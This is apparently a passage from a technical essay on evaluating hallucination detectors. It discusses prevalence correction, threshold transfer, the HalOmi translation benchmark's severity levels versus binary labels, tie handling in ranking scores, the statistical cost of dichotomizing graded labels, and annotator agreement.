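If a benchmark's builders enrich it only by class, for example by keeping every hallucinated output and a random tenth of the clean ones, recall and the false positive rate stay the same on average. Other metrics can then be corrected by replacing the benchmark's prevalence with the one expected in use. Ferrer recommends this for expected cost, and it also works for precision, F1 and MCC. Correcting precision at every threshold gives a corrected PR-AUC.

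Reweighting the data to the expected prevalence uses all 943 of RAGTruth's hallucinated responses. Discarding hallucinated responses to reach a prevalence of 5% would leave only about 91 of them and make the estimate of recall much less certain.

Builders rarely know which outputs are hallucinated before annotators read them, so they select outputs that look suspicious, which also changes the error rates. Suppose a screening tool flags 500 of 10,000 outputs. Annotators label all 500 and find 60 hallucinations. They also label 500 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs, chosen at random, and find 2. Each output in this random sample represents 19 of the 9,500, so the estimated total is 60 + 2 × 19 = 98 hallucinations, or about 1% of all outputs.

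A new detector then catches 50 of the 60 hallucinations in the suspicious group but neither of the 2 in the random group. It raises 88 false alarms in the suspicious group and 5 in the random group.

| | No correction | Correcting only the prevalence | Weighting each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 6.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Recall | 81% | 81% | 51% |
| False positive rate | 9.9% | 9.9% | 1.8% |
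| Precision | 35% | 7% | 21% |

Correcting only for prevalence makes precision look far too low, because the suspicious clean outputs are harder to classify than ordinary ones. It also makes recall look too high, because the benchmark contains few of the hallucinations that the screening tool missed. Weighting each output by the number of outputs it represents fixes both problems.

The weighted figures are less certain, however, because two of the hallucinations the detector missed stand for 38. If it had caught one of them, its estimated recall would have been 70% instead of 51%. Weighting also requires the builders to record how likely each output was to enter the benchmark, and it cannot correct for outputs that had no chance of being included. HalOmi, the subject of the next section, selected many of its translations in this way.

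### Why a threshold may not transfer

A threshold tuned on a benchmark enriched with hallucinations can be wrong in use, even if the detector ranks outputs equally well in both settings. Suppose a detector's probabilities are accurate at RAGTruth's prevalence of 35%, so half of the responses it scores at 50% are hallucinated. At 5% prevalence, responses with the same features are much less likely to be hallucinated, because clean responses of every kind are more common relative to hallucinated ones.

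The correction works on odds, the probability of a hallucination divided by the probability of none. It takes three steps.

1. Convert the detector's probability into odds. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1.
2. Multiply by the new odds of a hallucination and divide by the old ones. The odds are 0.053 at 5% prevalence and 0.544 on RAGTruth, so the result is 0.097.
3. Convert back into a probability: 0.097 / 1.097, or about 9%.

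The table shows the actual probability of hallucination at each prevalence when the detector outputs 50%. The last two columns give the threshold that minimizes expected loss when applied to the detector's original probabilities.

| Prevalence | True meaning of "50%" | Threshold if both errors cost the same | Threshold if a miss costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.09 |
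| 5% | 9% | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.98 | 0.84 |

A threshold of 0.5 is therefore close to ideal at 5% prevalence if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but much too high on RAGTruth with the same weighting. These thresholds apply only if the probabilities are accurate. Liu and colleagues found that the judges were overconfident on average, so their probabilities would need correcting on labelled data first.

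A limit on the share of flags that are wrong doesn't transfer to data with fewer hallucinations either. On RAGTruth, 8% of the flags from pplx are wrong, which would satisfy a limit of 10%. With the same threshold and error rates, 47% would be wrong at 5% prevalence and 82% at 1%.

Some researchers flag a fixed share of items instead. *VAE-Inf* flags the 0.17% of card transactions with the highest scores because 0.17% of the dataset is fraudulent. To use this rule, researchers must know the right prevalence in advance. If a system flagged the top 35% of responses because 35% of RAGTruth is hallucinated, its precision on data with a prevalence of 5% would be at most 14%, even with a perfect ranking.

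## What changed when a translation benchmark's four severity levels were reduced to two?

Dale and colleagues released the HalOmi benchmark in 2023 with four severity levels and measured how well hallucination detectors ranked translations by severity. The best detector overall was BLASER-QE, a model that estimates how close a translation is in meaning to its source. In 2024, Benkirane and colleagues merged the three levels of hallucination into one, which made the labels binary, and scored detectors by MCC. The language model Llama3-70B scored highest.

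HalOmi's counts show that merging the labels can explain only a small part of the change of winner. The metric and the prompts also changed, and BLASER-QE now needed a threshold.

### How Dale and colleagues built HalOmi

HalOmi covers 18 translation directions. Ten are between English and a high-resource language, which has plenty of text for training (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian or Spanish). Six are between English and a language with little such text (Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba). The other two are between Spanish and Yoruba, and the translation model was trained on no parallel sentences for that pair.

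All the translations come from the smallest version of Meta's NLLB-200 model. Dale and colleagues chose it because it was the most popular version and potentially the one that hallucinates most. The source sentences come from FLORES-200, a standard collection for testing translation. For 13 of the translation directions, Dale and colleagues added online comments, mostly from Wikipedia discussion pages, because they expected few hallucinations on clean text.

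They then used eight existing measures of translation quality to find suspicious translations and selected items in three ways. The totals below sum their counts across all directions.

| How they selected the translations | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At random, all equally likely | 747 | 26% |
| At random, with suspicious ones more likely | 1,125 | 39% |
| The most suspicious ones | 993 | 35% |

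Only the first group fairly represents how often the model hallucinated on these sources, and it has just 39 to 51 translations per direction. The dataset records how each item was selected, so researchers can separate the groups.

Several of the detectors that Dale and colleagues tested were also used to help select the data. Neither BLASER-QE nor the language models that Benkirane and colleagues tested later were used in this way, so the selection doesn't obviously favor BLASER-QE or the language models when the two are compared.

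Two professional translators worked on each language. Both first had to pass a 15-item test that included five mistranslations they had to tell apart from hallucinations. One translator then labelled the data and the other reviewed the labels. The review probably caught many slips, but the second translator didn't label the data independently, so we can't tell how often two translators would choose the same level.

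The levels depend only on the number of hallucinated words, from one or two for a small hallucination to nearly all for a full one. In one English-to-Spanish example, "Oh" is translated as "Why don't you do it?" In another, the translation of "Bye" adds "amigo". Both count as hallucinations, so they have the same label after the merger.

### How the severity-ranking score works

Dale and colleagues calculate the severity-ranking score separately for each direction, in three steps.

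1. Form every possible pair of translations with different severity labels.
2. Find the pairs that the detector ranks incorrectly, with the less severe translation above the more severe one.
3. Subtract the share of incorrectly ranked pairs from 1.

Suppose four translations have the labels none, small, partial and full, and a detector gives them scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The detector ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly and gets only the small and partial pair wrong, so its severity-ranking score is 5/6, or 0.83. Merging the three hallucination levels into one leaves only the three pairs that include the clean translation. The detector ranks all three correctly, so its score rises to 1. With two labels, the measure is the same as AUROC, as Dale and colleagues note.

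When hallucinations are rare, the severity levels barely affect this score. The English-to-Russian data contain 141 clean translations, 1 small hallucination, 2 partial ones and 2 full ones. Of the 713 pairs with different labels, 705 compare a clean translation with a hallucinated one, and only 8 compare hallucinations of different severity.

The table gives the same calculation for other directions, using the counts from Benkirane and colleagues.

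| Direction | None | Small | Partial | Full | Share of pairs that compare two hallucination levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 141 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.1% |
| English to Arabic | 136 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.8% |
| Chinese to English | 127 | 9 | 7 | 16 | 7.3% |
| English to Kashmiri | 111 | 8 | 30 | 35 | 16.2% |
| English to Manipuri | 78 | 52 | 54 | 13 | 31.1% |
| Manipuri to English | 43 | 45 | 58 | 6 | 40.8% |

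Chinese to English has the highest share of any high-resource direction. So the severity-ranking score for all of these directions was already close to an AUROC for binary labels before the four levels were merged into two.

### Why Benkirane and colleagues merged the levels

Benkirane and colleagues wanted to test whether general language models could detect hallucinations in translations. They used binary labels because the classes were imbalanced and to make evaluation easier. In 11 of the 18 translation directions, at least one hallucination level has fewer than five translations. They considered severity ranking better for most applications, but thought results based on so few examples might lack significance and fail to generalize.

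The English-to-Russian data has only one small hallucination, so a detector's recall on that level can only be 0% or 100%. This is a good argument against scoring each level separately.

The argument is weaker against the severity-ranking score, which pools the pairs from all levels. That score is unreliable for English to Russian because it has only five hallucinations of any kind, and merging levels doesn't add any. If a detector moves one of the five from the top of the ranking to the bottom, its score falls by about 0.2, with or without severity levels. *OTTAWA* reports that ALTI, which measures how much each translated word depends on the source, had a severity-ranking score of 0.97 from English to German but 0.36 from English to Russian. With so few hallucinations, much of that gap could be chance.

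The better argument for the binary setup is that someone choosing which translations to send to a human needs a yes-or-no decision on each one, and MCC measures how good those decisions are.

### How the ranking of detectors changed

Benkirane and colleagues compared BLASER-QE with twelve other detectors. Eight were language models from 2024, which they asked whether each translation contained a hallucination. The other four compared embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the source and the translation, and treated low similarity as a sign of hallucination.

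Benkirane and colleagues used the 301 translations in the two German-English directions as a validation set for choosing prompts and thresholds. The other 16 directions were the test set. In a secondary experiment, they also ran all the detectors on the original four severity levels.

| | Severity ranking, high-resource | Severity ranking, other | Severity ranking, all | MCC, high-resource | MCC, other | MCC, all |
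|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLASER-QE | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.46 | about 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.63 | about 0.23 | 0.43 |

BLASER-QE's overall MCC of 0.38 follows from the five-point lead the paper reports for Llama3-70B. The two values marked "about" follow from the averages, since half of the 16 test directions are high-resource.

Llama3-70B ranked first because of its scores in the high-resource directions. In the other eight, BLASER-QE apparently did better than Llama3-70B on both measures. Claude Sonnet was the best language model in those eight, with an average MCC about the same as BLASER-QE's, but it scored only 0.55 on severity ranking, compared with 0.75 for BLASER-QE.

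Benkirane and colleagues also report that at least one new detector beat BLASER-QE in 13 of the 16 directions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because on test sets with as few as five hallucinations, the best of twelve detectors will often beat a single other detector by chance.

### How much of the reversal comes from merging?

We can calculate the largest effect that merging the levels could have had on the high-resource directions. If the labels change but every detector's output stays the same, the pairs that compare two hallucination levels disappear, and the severity-ranking score becomes an ordinary AUROC on the remaining pairs.

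BLASER-QE would still score higher than the best language models on these directions after the merger. The language models averaged 0.80. The merger would help them most if they had ranked every pair it removes incorrectly, but their average would still be below 0.84. It would hurt BLASER-QE most if BLASER-QE had ranked all of those pairs correctly, which would lower its average from 0.88 to 0.87.

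Merging the levels therefore can't explain why Llama3-70B overtook BLASER-QE on the high-resource directions. Some other part of the evaluation must explain it, most likely the threshold.

The embedding detectors are the best evidence for this. Ten of the twelve new detectors had a higher MCC than BLASER-QE on the high-resource directions. Eight of the twelve were language models and four used embeddings, so at least two of the ten were embedding detectors. Yet on severity ranking the four embedding detectors scored between 0.86 and 0.88, no better than BLASER-QE. They don't use prompts, and like BLASER-QE they output a continuous score. Their gain in MCC over BLASER-QE must come mainly from where the thresholds fell and how MCC scored the resulting decisions.

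BLASER-QE rates translations from 1, for unrelated sentences, to 5, for sentences with the same meaning. Severity ranking uses these ratings directly, but MCC requires a threshold to separate hallucinations from other translations. Benkirane and colleagues chose the thresholds for embedding detectors by maximizing F1 on the German-English validation set, which contains only 29 hallucinations. They say this set was also the source of the thresholds for all other detectors except language models. For the language models, they used it to choose the prompt with the highest MCC, so they tuned the prompt choice directly for the metric they later used to compare all the detectors.

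A German-English threshold is especially risky for the other languages. About 10% of the German-English translations are hallucinated, compared with 72% from Manipuri to English. Suppose a certain BLASER-QE rating means a 10% chance of hallucination in the German-English data. If the rating were equally informative for Manipuri, it would mean a 73% chance there, so a threshold that reasonably accepts such a translation in the German-English data would miss a probable hallucination in the Manipuri data. This is consistent with Benkirane and colleagues' observation that BLASER-QE missed far more hallucinations than Sonnet did on the low-resource directions.

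They recognized the problem and recommended cross-validation, which would tune and test detectors on different parts of each language's data. They had planned to do this themselves, but running the commercial models was too expensive.

The MCC result is still meaningful, because anyone who set a BLASER-QE threshold on German-English and used it for Manipuri would get those poor decisions. But it applies only to BLASER-QE with that threshold, and a better threshold might improve the MCC considerably without any change to the model.

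### The prompts changed too

In the binary test, the language models had to answer "Hallucination" or "No Hallucination". In the severity test, they had to choose one of four levels, which the prompt defined by the number of hallucinated words. A model may be good at noticing unrelated content but bad at counting words, so the two tests measure somewhat different abilities.

Prompt wording had a large effect even when the labels and the metric stayed the same. Benkirane and colleagues tried seven versions of the binary prompt on German-English. Claude Opus's MCC ranged from 0.50 to 0.73, while Llama3-70B's stayed between 0.72 and 0.81. The 0.23 range for Opus is more than four times Llama3-70B's 0.05 lead over BLASER-QE on the test set.

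The order of the language models also changed between the two tests on German-English. Of the eight models, GPT-4o had the best average on severity ranking (0.83) and the worst on binary MCC (0.46). Merging the severity levels can't be the main reason here either, because only about 2% of the pairs in these two directions compare different levels of hallucination.

One possible explanation is that GPT-4o raised many false alarms. A detector that caught all 29 hallucinations and falsely flagged 20% of the clean translations would have an AUROC of 0.90 but an MCC of only 0.53. The published results don't include the confusion matrices needed to check this.

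### Did ties count as errors?

Language models had another disadvantage in the severity test because they could give only four answers, so many translations with different labels received the same answer. A detector with a continuous score almost never produces such ties.

Dale and colleagues don't specify in their definition how to score ties. If only incorrectly ranked pairs count as errors, ties aren't errors, and a model that labelled every translation clean would get a perfect score. But they also state that the measure is equivalent to AUROC, which would count each tie as half right and give the same model 0.5. Benkirane and colleagues don't describe how they treated ties either, but some of their scores suggest that they counted each one as a full error.

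The lowest score in their results is 0.04, for Command R+ on translations from English to Manipuri. If ties counted as half right, Command R+ would have to rank almost every pair backwards to score so low. It is much more likely that ties did not count as half right and that Command R+ labelled nearly every translation clean.

The table shows how three hypothetical sets of answers would score under each rule.

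| Hypothetical answers | Tie = error | Tie = half right | Tie = no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every translation is clean | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| English to Manipuri: 3 of 13 full hallucinations found, everything else called clean | 0.04 | 0.52 | 1 |
| English to Arabic: 2 of 4 full hallucinations found, everything else called clean | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1 |

The second row matches the published score of Command R+ when ties count as errors. The third matches the 0.25 that Mistral 8x22b, another language model, scored for English to Arabic. Other sets of answers could produce the same scores, so the matches alone don't prove which answers the models gave.

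The overall pattern is more convincing. Of the 128 severity-ranking scores for language models, 42 are below 0.5, compared with none of the 80 for BLASER-QE and the embedding detectors. If ties counted as half right, the language models must have done worse than chance in a third of all cases, even though they did fairly well on high-resource languages. If ties counted as errors, we would expect scores below 0.5 from cautious models that rarely flag anything.

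BLASER-QE's large lead on severity ranking may be partly a result of how the score treats ties, though this remains an inference. BLASER-QE scored 0.81 overall and Claude Sonnet scored 0.65. If every pair for which Sonnet received no credit were a tie, and each tie counted as half right, its score would rise to about 0.82. Some of those pairs were surely real mistakes, so its corrected score would be lower.

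The reversal between the two tests therefore has at least two likely causes unrelated to the merger. The treatment of ties probably made the language models look worse on severity ranking, and a poorly placed threshold probably made BLASER-QE look worse on MCC.

Researchers could isolate the effect of merging the labels by recalculating AUROC from each detector's existing scores, counting ties as half right with both the original and the merged labels. They could isolate the effect of the prompt by turning the language models' four-level answers into yes-or-no decisions and comparing these with the answers to the binary prompt.

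### What merging left unchanged

Merging the hallucination levels didn't change the number of clean translations. In the English-to-Russian data, the smallest class grew from one item to five, which is still too few to estimate MCC precisely.

Hallucinations are not always the rare class. Across the eight high-resource test directions, 13% of translations are hallucinated, compared with 41% across the other eight. Hallucinations are the majority in both Manipuri directions.

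| Direction | Hallucinated | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 5 | 146 | 3.4% |
| English to Arabic | 8 | 144 | 5.6% |
| Spanish to English | 33 | 160 | 20.6% |
| Yoruba to Spanish | 72 | 152 | 47.4% |
| English to Manipuri | 119 | 197 | 60.4% |
| Manipuri to English | 109 | 152 | 71.7% |

MCC depends on prevalence, so the averages that Benkirane and colleagues report combine scores that aren't directly comparable. The averages also give English to Russian, with 5 hallucinations, as much weight as Manipuri to English, with 109. Llama3-70B's five-point lead has no published confidence interval and could easily be partly luck.

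Merging the levels also changes what the positive class consists of. In English-to-Chinese translation, 20 of the 29 hallucinations are full. In Manipuri-to-English translation, only 6 of the 109 are full, and 45 are small. A detector that finds every full hallucination but no milder ones could therefore have high recall in the first direction and very low recall in the second.

### Errors in the published figures

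In the severity-ranking table, Claude Opus and Llama3-70B have the same score in all 16 translation directions, although their scores on the German-English validation set differ. One row is almost certainly a copy of the other, so the 0.65 for Llama3-70B may belong to Opus. The top score for language models is the same either way, because Claude Sonnet, whose row is different, also scored 0.65.

For English to Russian, the main text gives 148 translations with 4 full hallucinations, while the appendix gives 146 with 2. The original benchmark supports the appendix. Dale and colleagues' selection counts for this direction add up to 146, and they write that at least 1% of the translations in every direction are full hallucinations, which fits 2 of 146 (1.4%). With 4 of 148, the lowest share in any direction would have been 2.7%.

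Benkirane and colleagues give Llama3-70B's average lead over BLASER-QE as five points in their results section but two points in their introduction. If two is correct, BLASER-QE's average MCC was about 0.41 instead of 0.38. Llama3-70B would still come first, but its lead would be even harder to distinguish from chance.

### Later work on HalOmi and newer benchmarks

*OTTAWA*, also from 2024, kept HalOmi's four severity levels and the severity-ranking score instead of merging the levels. It introduced a detector that matches words in a translation to words in the source and treats words without a match as possible hallucinations.

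| | High-resource | Low-resource | Spanish-Yoruba | All 18 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OTTAWA* | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| BLASER-QE | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

BLASER-QE's scores also provide a check on Benkirane and colleagues' results. In 12 of the 16 directions that both studies cover, the two scores differ by at most 0.01. The other four match if we swap Yoruba and Manipuri, so one of the two tables probably has those languages switched. The severity-ranking results for BLASER-QE therefore seem reliable, but the agreement is not evidence about ties, because BLASER-QE hardly ever produces them.

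Other researchers have used BLASER-QE as a yes-or-no detector. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method for training language models to avoid hallucinations. The method translates a large amount of text and uses every translation whose hallucination score is above a fixed threshold as an example of what the model should not produce. It needs a threshold because each translation must be either included in the training data or left out.

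HalOmi's translations come from a model released in 2022. Many newer language models show almost no hallucinations on existing translation benchmarks, according to Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025), the study Slator describes, addresses this with a benchmark of 5,435 difficult cases in 11 directions from English. Four leading models produced candidate translations, which other models and then human experts checked. The benchmark distinguishes between departures from the instructions and departures from the source, so its categories are types of error, not grades of severity.

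Another solution is to create hallucinations on purpose. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) takes correct English translations of Sinhala sentences and corrupts them in five ways. This produced 45,000 labelled examples from 7,500 source sentences. The detector experiments use a balanced subset of 15,000, so small counts and class imbalance are no longer a problem.

But a worse detector can score higher when the hallucinations are artificial. Dale and colleagues tested this by weakening the connection between the source and the translation inside NLLB, which made it hallucinate more. The model's own log-probability detected hallucinations better than ALTI on natural translations, at 0.79 to 0.74, but ALTI was better on the artificial ones, at 0.83 to 0.72. ALTI still scored higher on the artificial data when both datasets had the same number of each type of error, so the reversal wasn't due to prevalence.

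## What does a yes-or-no label lose, and what does it gain?

Suppose two detectors check the 2,564 HalOmi translations in the 16 directions that Benkirane and colleagues used for testing. Of these, 1,859 are clean, 220 contain a small hallucination, 287 a partial one and 198 a full one. Each detector raises 200 false alarms and misses 198 hallucinations. The first misses every full hallucination, where almost the whole translation is unrelated to the source, while the second misses only small hallucinations, which consist of one or two words.

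If all three levels count as "hallucinated", the detectors have identical confusion matrices, with 507 true positives and 1,659 true negatives, so they have the same MCC (0.61) and the same value for every other score based on the matrix. Their scores differ only when the cut-point (the lowest severity that counts as "yes") is raised.

| Lowest level that counts as "yes" | Positive cases | Prevalence | MCC, detector that misses all full hallucinations | MCC, detector that misses only small ones |
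|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 705 | 27.5% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Partial | 485 | 18.9% | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Full | 198 | 7.7% | −0.18 | 0.47 |

In the last row, the detector that misses only small hallucinations still finds all 198 full ones. Its MCC is lower than in the row above because its flags on partial hallucinations now count as false alarms.

A detector that finds invented words but overlooks wholly invented sentences is an extreme example, but real models with similar average accuracy can also differ greatly in which errors they handle well. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) asked language models to identify the type of error, if any, in 519 claims about documents. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost the same average accuracy over six error types and error-free claims, at 60.5% and 59.6%. But GPT-4o correctly labelled 50% of the claims that attributed something to the wrong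 person or thing, compared with 9% for DeepSeek. For claims that reversed a cause or a sequence of events, the figures were 3% for GPT-4o and 27% for DeepSeek. These aren't detection rates, because a model could also fail by noticing an error and naming the wrong type.

### The cost of cutting a scale in two

Dichotomizing a graded quantity means splitting it into two groups. In *The Cost of Dichotomization*, Cohen (1983) calculated how much this weakens a correlation. Suppose severity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and has a correlation of r with a detector's score. The calculation takes four steps.

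1. Put severity and the score on scales with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average score at severity x is then rx.
2. Label an item 1 if its severity is above the cut-point and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of items labelled 1. The covariance of the label with the score is r times the average of (severity × label).
3. For a normal distribution, that average equals h, the height of the bell curve at the cut-point. The covariance is therefore rh.
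4. The label has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and the score has a standard deviation of 1. Dividing the covariance by both gives the new correlation, r × h / √(p(1 − p)).

The multiplier h / √(p(1 − p)) depends only on the share of positive cases, and it shrinks as they become rarer.

| Share labelled "yes" | Multiplier | A correlation of 0.60 becomes | Items needed, compared with graded labels |
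|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.48 | about 1.6 times |
| 16% | 0.66 | 0.40 | about 2.3 times |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.28 | about 4.5 times |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.16 | about 14 times |

The last column, roughly one over the square of the multiplier, gives the number of items a study needs to show that the score and severity are related at all. In Cohen's example, a study with 84 cases has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30. After a cut at the mean, it needs 133 cases for the same chance.

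Cohen also compares a cut at the mean to discarding 38% of the cases, and a cut one standard deviation from the mean to discarding 55%. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, compare a cut at the median to discarding a third of the data.

MCC involves a second cut, because a threshold also turns the detector's score into a yes or no. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) points out that the effect of two cuts can't be calculated by applying the multiplier twice, as Cohen had assumed. If both cuts are at the mean, a correlation of r becomes 2 × arcsin(r) / π, with the angle in radians. A detector whose score has a correlation of 0.60 with severity would then have an MCC of 0.41, and a correlation of 0.90 would give 0.71. The drop is larger when the cuts are further from the mean.

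A detector can therefore have a modest MCC and still track severity quite well. Whether that matters depends on the detector's use, and someone who only needs to know whether a translation contains any hallucination loses nothing by ignoring the grades.

### Severity labels don't follow a bell curve

Most outputs in a typical benchmark contain no hallucination, so their severity is exactly zero. In the HalOmi test set, 72.5% of the translations have none. Cohen thought that the multipliers in real data might be 1% to 15% higher than the normal distribution implies, and that only extreme distributions would behave very differently. A severity scale with most of its items at zero may be one of those extreme distributions.

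MacCallum and colleagues think that dichotomizing is rarely justified, but one of their two exceptions, a count that is zero for many cases, fits HalOmi well. If researchers ask people how many cigarettes they smoke a day, many answer zero, and the rest give a range of numbers. Splitting the sample into smokers and nonsmokers separates two real groups, although it discards the difference between light and heavy smokers. HalOmi's levels come from counts of hallucinated words, and most translations have none. *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002) likewise accepts dichotomizing when a variable is highly skewed or its relation to another variable is nonlinear.

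We can calculate the loss for HalOmi from the counts by giving each level a number and correlating those numbers with the yes-or-no label. This correlation is the multiplier if the detector's average score rises in proportion to the numbers.

| Lowest level that counts as "yes" | Multiplier if severity were normal | HalOmi, levels valued 0, 1, 2, 3 | HalOmi, levels valued 0, 1, 3, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
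| Small | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Partial | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Full | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

If the levels are equally spaced, merging all three kinds of hallucination keeps 91% of the correlation, so the bell-curve formula greatly overstates the loss. But if a full hallucination is ten times as bad as a small one, merging all three keeps only 71%, while a label that marks only full hallucinations would keep 94%. The annotators also marked which words were hallucinated, but neither the levels nor a count of those words measures harm, so estimating how much a binary label loses requires a separate judgment about how bad each level is.

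Severity can also have two peaks. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade hallucinations, meaning transcribed words that nobody said, from seven speech-recognition systems as minor, moderate or severe. "Moderate" was the rarest grade for every system, and most of the hallucinations were either harmless filler or a serious change of meaning. Splitting such a scale in the middle separates few similar cases, so it should lose less information than splitting a bell curve. A yes-or-no hallucination label instead splits the scale between "none" and "minor", which groups the filler with the serious errors.

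A graded scale needs only a few levels to avoid most of the loss. Altman and Royston write that four or five groups can keep most of the information, and *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* notes that the loss of statistical power is greatest with the crudest grouping. HalOmi has four levels, but one holds nearly three quarters of the test items, so it probably keeps less information than four evenly filled groups would.

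### Choosing the cut-point

The cut-point determines how imbalanced a dataset is, so high imbalance reported in a paper may result from where the cut-point was set. In HalOmi's test set, negatives outnumber positives by 2.6 to 1 when every hallucination counts as positive and by 12 to 1 when only full hallucinations do. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% at both cut-points would have an MCC of 0.77 at the lower one and 0.65 at the higher one, only because positives are rarer.

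The cut-point can also change which model seems to hallucinate more. Bao and colleagues ranked ten language models on FaithBench, where each summary is labelled consistent, benign, questionable or unwanted. The table gives the share of summaries that count as hallucinated for three of the models.

| | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |
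| Phi-3-mini | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 75% | 84% |

Claude-3.5-Sonnet's hallucination rate is 21 points lower than Qwen2.5-7B's if only unwanted content counts, but the two rates are the same if benign content, such as added common knowledge, counts too. In about a fifth of Claude's summaries, the worst hallucination was benign. Phi-3-mini's rate is higher than Claude's under the first count and lower under the second. The percentages imply only 61 summaries per model, so small gaps could be chance, but the change in the gap between Claude and Qwen is large.

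Altman and Royston warn against trying several cut-points and keeping the one with the most convincing result, because this exaggerates the effect and makes confidence intervals too narrow. Developers can make the same mistake when they report benchmark results. In the HalOmi example, the developers of the detector that misses only small hallucinations would benefit from a cut at "partial", while the developers of its rival would benefit from merging all three levels. Evaluators should fix the cut-point before anyone sees the scores.

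Altman and Royston also advise against cutting at the sample median, because the cut-point then differs between studies and their results are hard to compare. Cutting at the worst 10% of each sample to label hallucinations would have the same problem.

A good cut-point marks a place where people would act differently. Asgari and colleagues classed hallucinations as major rather minor if they could change the patient's diagnosis or management, which is a sensible threshold for holding back a note. HalOmi's word counts don't offer such a natural line, because a translation's usefulness doesn't change at the third hallucinated word.

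When no single cut-point is convincing, developers can report results at every cut-point. This requires graded labels, which can be converted to yes-or-no labels later, because grades can't be recovered from a yes or no.

### What merging gains

Merging the grades of hallucination gives each class more items, which makes the estimated detection rate more precise. HalOmi has 705 hallucinations, of which 198 are full hallucinations. If a detector finds 80% of the full ones, the standard error of that rate is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points if it finds 80% of all 705. But the merged rate doesn't measure how well the detector finds full hallucinations in particular.

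Yes-or-no labels are also easier to produce, since annotators have one boundary to learn instead of several. When the labels distinguish severity, annotators have to notice a hallucination and then decide how bad it is, and they can disagree at either step.

People often expect binary labels to improve agreement between annotators also. FaithBench reports agreement for three ways of grouping its labels, using Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to that expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

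| Grouping | Summaries covered | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent / unwanted | leaves out benign and questionable | 0.748 |
| Consistent or benign / unwanted | leaves out questionable | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign / questionable / unwanted | all | 0.58 |

Agreement is higher for the simpler groupings, but these also leave out the summaries that people find hardest to judge. People disagree about "questionable" summaries by definition, so removing them would raise agreement under almost any labelling scheme. The figures therefore don't show how much agreement would improve if annotators had to answer yes or no for every summary. Bao and colleagues also used a different grouping from these three to score detectors, counting questionable summaries as hallucinated.

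All three figures were also calculated after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. When they first worked alone, alpha was as low as 0 in some cases. They could keep their original answer after the discussion if they were confident. The discussion probably improved the final labels, but an alpha of 0.748 afterwards doesn't mean that two new annotators would agree that well.

Whether merging levels improves agreement depends on which levels the annotators disagree about. Suppose two annotators grade 100 outputs. They agree that 80 are clean, 4 have a small hallucination and 6 a full one. On the other 10, one annotator chooses "clean" and the other "small", with each choosing "clean" five times. Cohen's kappa is 0.62 for the three levels. Merging "small" with "full" lowers it to 0.61, because all ten disagreements remain. Merging "small" with "clean" raises it to 1.

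MacCallum and colleagues reject the idea that two groups are more reliable than a fine scale. Reliability is the share of the variation that reflects real differences instead of random error. They simulated a measure with a reliability of 0.80 and cut it at the median, which lowered its reliability to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how they defined the true value after the cut. Reliability fell because a small random error is enough to put an item near the cut-point in the wrong group. The simulation assumes a bell curve, which has many items near its middle. A severity scale with few borderline items would lose less reliability, but FaithBench probably has many, because it deliberately selected summaries on which detectors disagreed.

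### Two meanings of "yes"

Annotators can also disagree with a label because they apply a different criterion. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied this with 900 answers from three small language models, which each answered the same 300 trivia and other factual questions. Every question came with a short reference answer.

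The team compared two criteria. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is false. The two differ when an answer is right and adds a true detail that the reference lacks. If the reference is just "Paris", for example, the answer "Paris, which lies on the Seine" is unfaithful but correct.

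One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness and found 401 hallucinated. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.88). Seven language models then judged the same answers with different prompts. The table shows four of them. Its kappas measure agreement with the human labels and are averaged over the three sets of answers. The false alarms are totals out of 499 correct answers, and the misses are totals out of 401 hallucinated ones.

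| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, correctness prompt | False alarms / misses, faithfulness prompt | False alarms / misses, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 381 / 4 | 76 / 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.72 | 255 / 15 | 58 / 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 84 / 43 | 54 / 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 | 0.33 | 216 / 108 | 26 / 260 |

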